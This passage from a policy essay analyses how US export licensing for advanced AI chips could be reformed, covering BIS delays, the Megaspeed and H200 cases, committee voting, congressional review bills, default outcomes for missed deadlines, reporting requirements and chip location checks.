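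Neither Singapore nor Malaysia was among the 18, and Megaspeed bought far more than the exempt amount, so Megaspeed would have needed licenses from May 15, 2025, the compliance date. But officials would have presumed approval until the national cap was reached, so they would have needed a reason to refuse. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June anyway. The rule would have come too late for the earlier purchases. After June, it would have mattered mainly if Megaspeed kept buying through other suppliers or related firms, as Chris McGuire says it did.

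Industry and several allied governments protested. A cap gives officials another reason to disagree, since one large order could use up a country's allowance and leave nothing for its other companies. BIS would also have had to track chips worldwide with a licensing staff that was already stretched. However, the exemption for small orders was more than twice the threshold in the November rule, so the Trump administration's replacement is stricter for some modest data centers.

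In May 2025, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, but BIS did not repeal it, and the worldwide requirement stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Exporters had to rely on a press release to know which parts of the law applied to them. Like the hold on Megaspeed's listing, this hold on a restriction let trade continue, but BIS announced this one, so companies and critics knew who had made the decision.

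### A vote or a neutral chair

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's 2023 review of BIS favored majority votes in the Operating Committee, where the Commerce chair now decides alone. According to counts BIS gave the House committee, agencies sent 1,042 applications to the Operating Committee from fiscal 2017 to 2019, and the chair went against their majority in 60 of them. A vote would therefore have reversed about 20 decisions a year, though some of these may have been refusals of applications that most agencies wanted to approve. Of the 255 approvals the chair made without consensus in those years, at least 195 did not go against a majority.

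Votes would therefore have made little difference to most of the licenses critics complained of. If Stephen Coonen is right that Defense's leaders failed to back their own staff, those leaders could also have failed to back them in a vote, just as they declined to appeal.

Mi-Yong Kim defended the neutral chair against an amendment that would have let a single agency's view prevail. That amendment would have gone much further than the ten-day rule of 1998. Kim's argument that decisions should be based on the regulations is weaker against a majority vote, because three agencies are less likely than one to be pursuing a private policy.

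It also depends on the chair being neutral, and reports that Kessler pushed staff to approve H200 sales over other departments' objections raise doubts about that. An under secretary can pressure a chair who works for Commerce more easily than he can pressure the representatives of State and Defense. This is a better argument for voting than the Huawei figures. A fixed term for the chair would address the same problem while keeping the kind of decision Kim wants. Neither reform would necessarily have changed the H200 licenses, because only State's resistance is on record, and State would have needed other votes.

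Agencies may be able to decide licenses for advanced chips by majority vote without a new law. The 2018 statute already permits majority decisions on "emerging or foundational technology". BIS would have to formally identify the chips as such technology and amend its regulations. BIS would give up some of its power by doing so, so Congress might have to insist on it.

### Review by Congress

The AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, would have Congress review licenses for advanced chips going to China and some other countries, much as it reviews large arms sales. The government would notify the responsible committees before issuing a license, and Congress would have 30 days to block it by joint resolution.

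The president can veto such a resolution. Presidents have vetoed resolutions against arms sales, including three in 2019, and Congress has never overridden one of these vetoes. Opponents of the H200 sales would therefore have needed a two-thirds vote in each chamber to stop licenses that President Trump supported, and most of the 21 applications that BIS had approved by May 2026 would presumably have survived.

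With advance notice, Congress would have learned the details sooner. The House committee published the approved numbers in November, months after BIS approved Tencent's purchase of 150,000 chips. Members could have asked earlier why a company on the Pentagon's list of alleged military affiliates was getting its full order, and whether Defense had objected. An official who hesitates to sign an appeal to the president may find it easier to answer a question from Congress.

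The bill would make exporters wait up to 30 days longer for each license, a short delay compared with the half year that the H200 review took. A bigger objection is that members of Congress weigh the interests of companies in their districts as well as security. The license could go ahead if Congress did nothing for 30 days, so supporters of a sale would have a reason to keep the sale off the agenda.

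### Forcing a decision on listings

The proposed MEGA Act is meant to force decisions on Entity List cases. Such a law would have helped with Megaspeed only if it started the 30-day clock when an agency submitted its proposal, rather than when the Commerce chair circulated it, and set a deadline for publishing an approved listing.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick received a memorandum on Megaspeed in May 2026. If State had formally proposed listing the company on May 31, the case would have reached the president by August 6, even after three votes and three appeals. Trump had reportedly approved action in May and did so again in August, so BIS could have published the listing about three months before it did. But if State and Defense never made a formal proposal, the new deadlines would never have started to run.

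A publication deadline would have had a larger effect on DeepSeek, CXMT and the other companies whose listings BIS reportedly withheld after the committee approved them. To protect trade talks with Beijing, the president would have had to overrule the committee or suspend the deadline. Listings would therefore be harder to withhold quietly, which supporters of a deadline would see as an advantage and negotiators as a drawback.

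Forced decisions could also produce bad listings. An agency with incomplete evidence may vote to list a company to be safe, and removal then takes a unanimous vote. A law that speeds up additions would be fairer if it also set a deadline for deciding removal requests.

### One chip application under three defaults

Another approach is to change what happens when officials miss a deadline. Suppose that on March 2, 2026, BIS registers an application to sell 20,000 H200 chips to a Chinese internet company. Commerce favors the sale, and Energy has no objection. On April 10, Defense recommends denial, and State asks for tighter conditions. The Operating Committee's chair should decide by April 24 but does not, and the 90 days run out on May 31.

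Under the present order, nothing happens on that date. Defense gets the result it wanted without winning a vote, although it cannot keep the case open by itself. Only Commerce can end the wait, by deciding the case.

| If officials miss the deadline | What happens to the application | Who gains from stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Present order | It stays open and the chips cannot ship | Opponents of the sale, and anyone in BIS who wants to avoid a decision |
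| Automatic approval | The exporter gets its license on May 31 | Commerce and the exporter |
| Automatic denial | BIS refuses the license on May 31 | Defense |
| Automatic escalation | It moves to the next committee, and to the president by May 16 | Nobody until it reaches the president, then opponents of the sale |

Automatic approval would favor Commerce, which runs the procedure. The chair could wait until May 31 without issuing a decision, leaving Defense nothing to appeal. State would also lose its conditions unless the law attached them to the license. Defense could best respond by sending the exporter questions, which pause the deadline, or by pressing BIS to return the application as incomplete. Under the supercomputer notice procedure of the 1990s, a sale could also proceed if the agencies stayed silent, and agencies did manage to object in time.

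A US rule of approval by default would have cleared many of the harmless applications that BIS held in 2025. It would also have approved any dangerous ones, and officials cannot undo a large delivery of chips. The rule would make more sense for sales to allies than to China.

Under automatic denial, the chips would stay where they are now, but the exporter would have an answer. It could appeal, apply again or offer the chips to another customer. An appeal would be difficult because an automatic refusal contains no reasons to rebut. BIS would have to state its grounds even when the refusal was automatic, and if it had those written and ready, it could presumably have decided on time.

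A default of automatic refusal would also have prevented the Dutch government from telling Beijing that it had not refused anything. In 2019 it would still have kept ASML's machine out of China, but the government would have had to take responsibility for the refusal, which ASML could then have contested. American negotiators would no longer be able to use pending licenses as leverage with Beijing.

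Escalation comes closest to settling the disagreement itself. When the chair missed the April 24 deadline, the case would go to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy without anyone signing an appeal. If that committee also failed to decide, the case would reach the Export Administration Review Board on May 5 and the president on May 16. Commerce could not win by withholding a decision, and Defense would have to persuade other departments.

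Escalation has two weaknesses. First, the president has no deadline, so the law would still need a default outcome if the president does not act. Under the 1979 Act, Commerce could proceed if the president did not respond within 20 days to a Defense request to block certain sales, which in effect favored Commerce at the last step. Second, there may be too many cases to escalate. BIS may have added about 4,000 applications to its backlog in 2025, and cabinet members cannot examine thousands of applications for machine parts and sensors. Congress could limit escalation to cases in which an agency has formally objected, of which there were 614 in fiscal 2023, and leave undisputed applications to some other remedy.

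None of these defaults works if the people who gain from a delay can also pause the clock. In the example, one list of questions sent before April 24 would pause it under all three defaults until the exporter answered. Limiting the number of questions, or requiring a second agency to agree to them, would prevent more stalling than shortening the deadline.

### Making delay visible

Congress has so far preferred to ask for information. A law that President Trump signed in August 2025 requires Commerce to report to Congress each year on applications to export to Chinese and certain other companies on the Entity List or a separate list of military buyers. The reports cover the buyer, the goods, their value and the decision. In 2020, Michael McCaul asked for much the same information about Huawei and SMIC, and he waited more than two years for part of it. The law makes such reporting routine,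 but it would reveal little about H200 licenses, because companies on the Entity List cannot qualify for them and the reports do not cover most approved buyers.

H.R. 8289, a House bill, deals more directly with the backlog. According to a summary by Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, Commerce would have to decide each application within 90 days of submission. If it had not decided within 120 days, it would have to tell the applicant why and what further information it needed. A missed deadline would not automatically approve or deny the application, so the exporter would still have to wait, as it does now.

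The bill's quarterly reports to Congress would be more useful than the notices. They would give separate counts of applications on hold, at another agency, signed off by a licensing officer and countersigned by a superior. These counts would help distinguish a shortage of staff from a deliberate hold. If 2,000 applications had an officer's signature but no countersignature, hiring more licensing officers would not fix the delay. Had Congress received such a report in early 2025, it would not have needed an anonymous letter from a former official to learn where applications were stuck.

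In *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (2026), lawyers Timura and Toussaint write that processing times have reached their highest level in more than 30 years. BIS's published average makes the delays look shorter because it leaves out open applications. H.R. 8289 would add the median, the time within which BIS completes half of its cases. The median would help an exporter with an ordinary application, but it could hide long delays even more than the average does. If BIS closes 80 applications after 40 days and the other 20 after 300, the average is 92 days and the median is 40.

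The bill partly avoids this by also requiring a count of applications pending for 90 days or more, with the reasons. A count does not distinguish a 91-day-old application from a two-year-old one, so the reports should also give the applications' ages. They should also link each resubmitted application to the original. Otherwise BIS could return its oldest cases without action, and they would count as new when resubmitted.

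The bill would have the Government Accountability Office audit a year of licensing decisions and publish the results. The quarterly reports would go to two congressional committees, so exporters might still see only what those committees released. These reports would cover licenses but not proposed listings, so Megaspeed would not have appeared in them.

### Staff and location checks

H.R. 8289 would require officers with relevant expertise to review every application, which responds to semiconductor exporters who say too few of BIS's staff understand their products. But requiring expertise does not add qualified staff, and if only one officer is qualified to review a technology, sending every application to that officer could lengthen the queue. Hiring more engineers would speed up the classification of chips and the study of data center contracts, and would give the agencies better facts,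 but it would not have settled whether the US government wanted Alibaba to have H200s.

Some technical checks could replace a judgment that agencies now dispute. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method measures how long a chip takes to answer signals from servers at known places, which limits how far the chip can be from each server. Regular location checks could have done much to settle in 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, and Commerce would have had less reason to wait for better evidence. According to The Tech Portal, the government has hidden trackers in some chip shipments, but trackers cover only the shipments that officials already suspect.

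Location checks are less useful for H200s already in China. Signal timing may confirm that a chip is in a certain region, but it is unlikely to distinguish an approved buyer's data center from a military-linked university in the same city. And a chip in Malaysia used only by Alibaba would pass every location check, so officials would still have to find out from the data center who its customers are.
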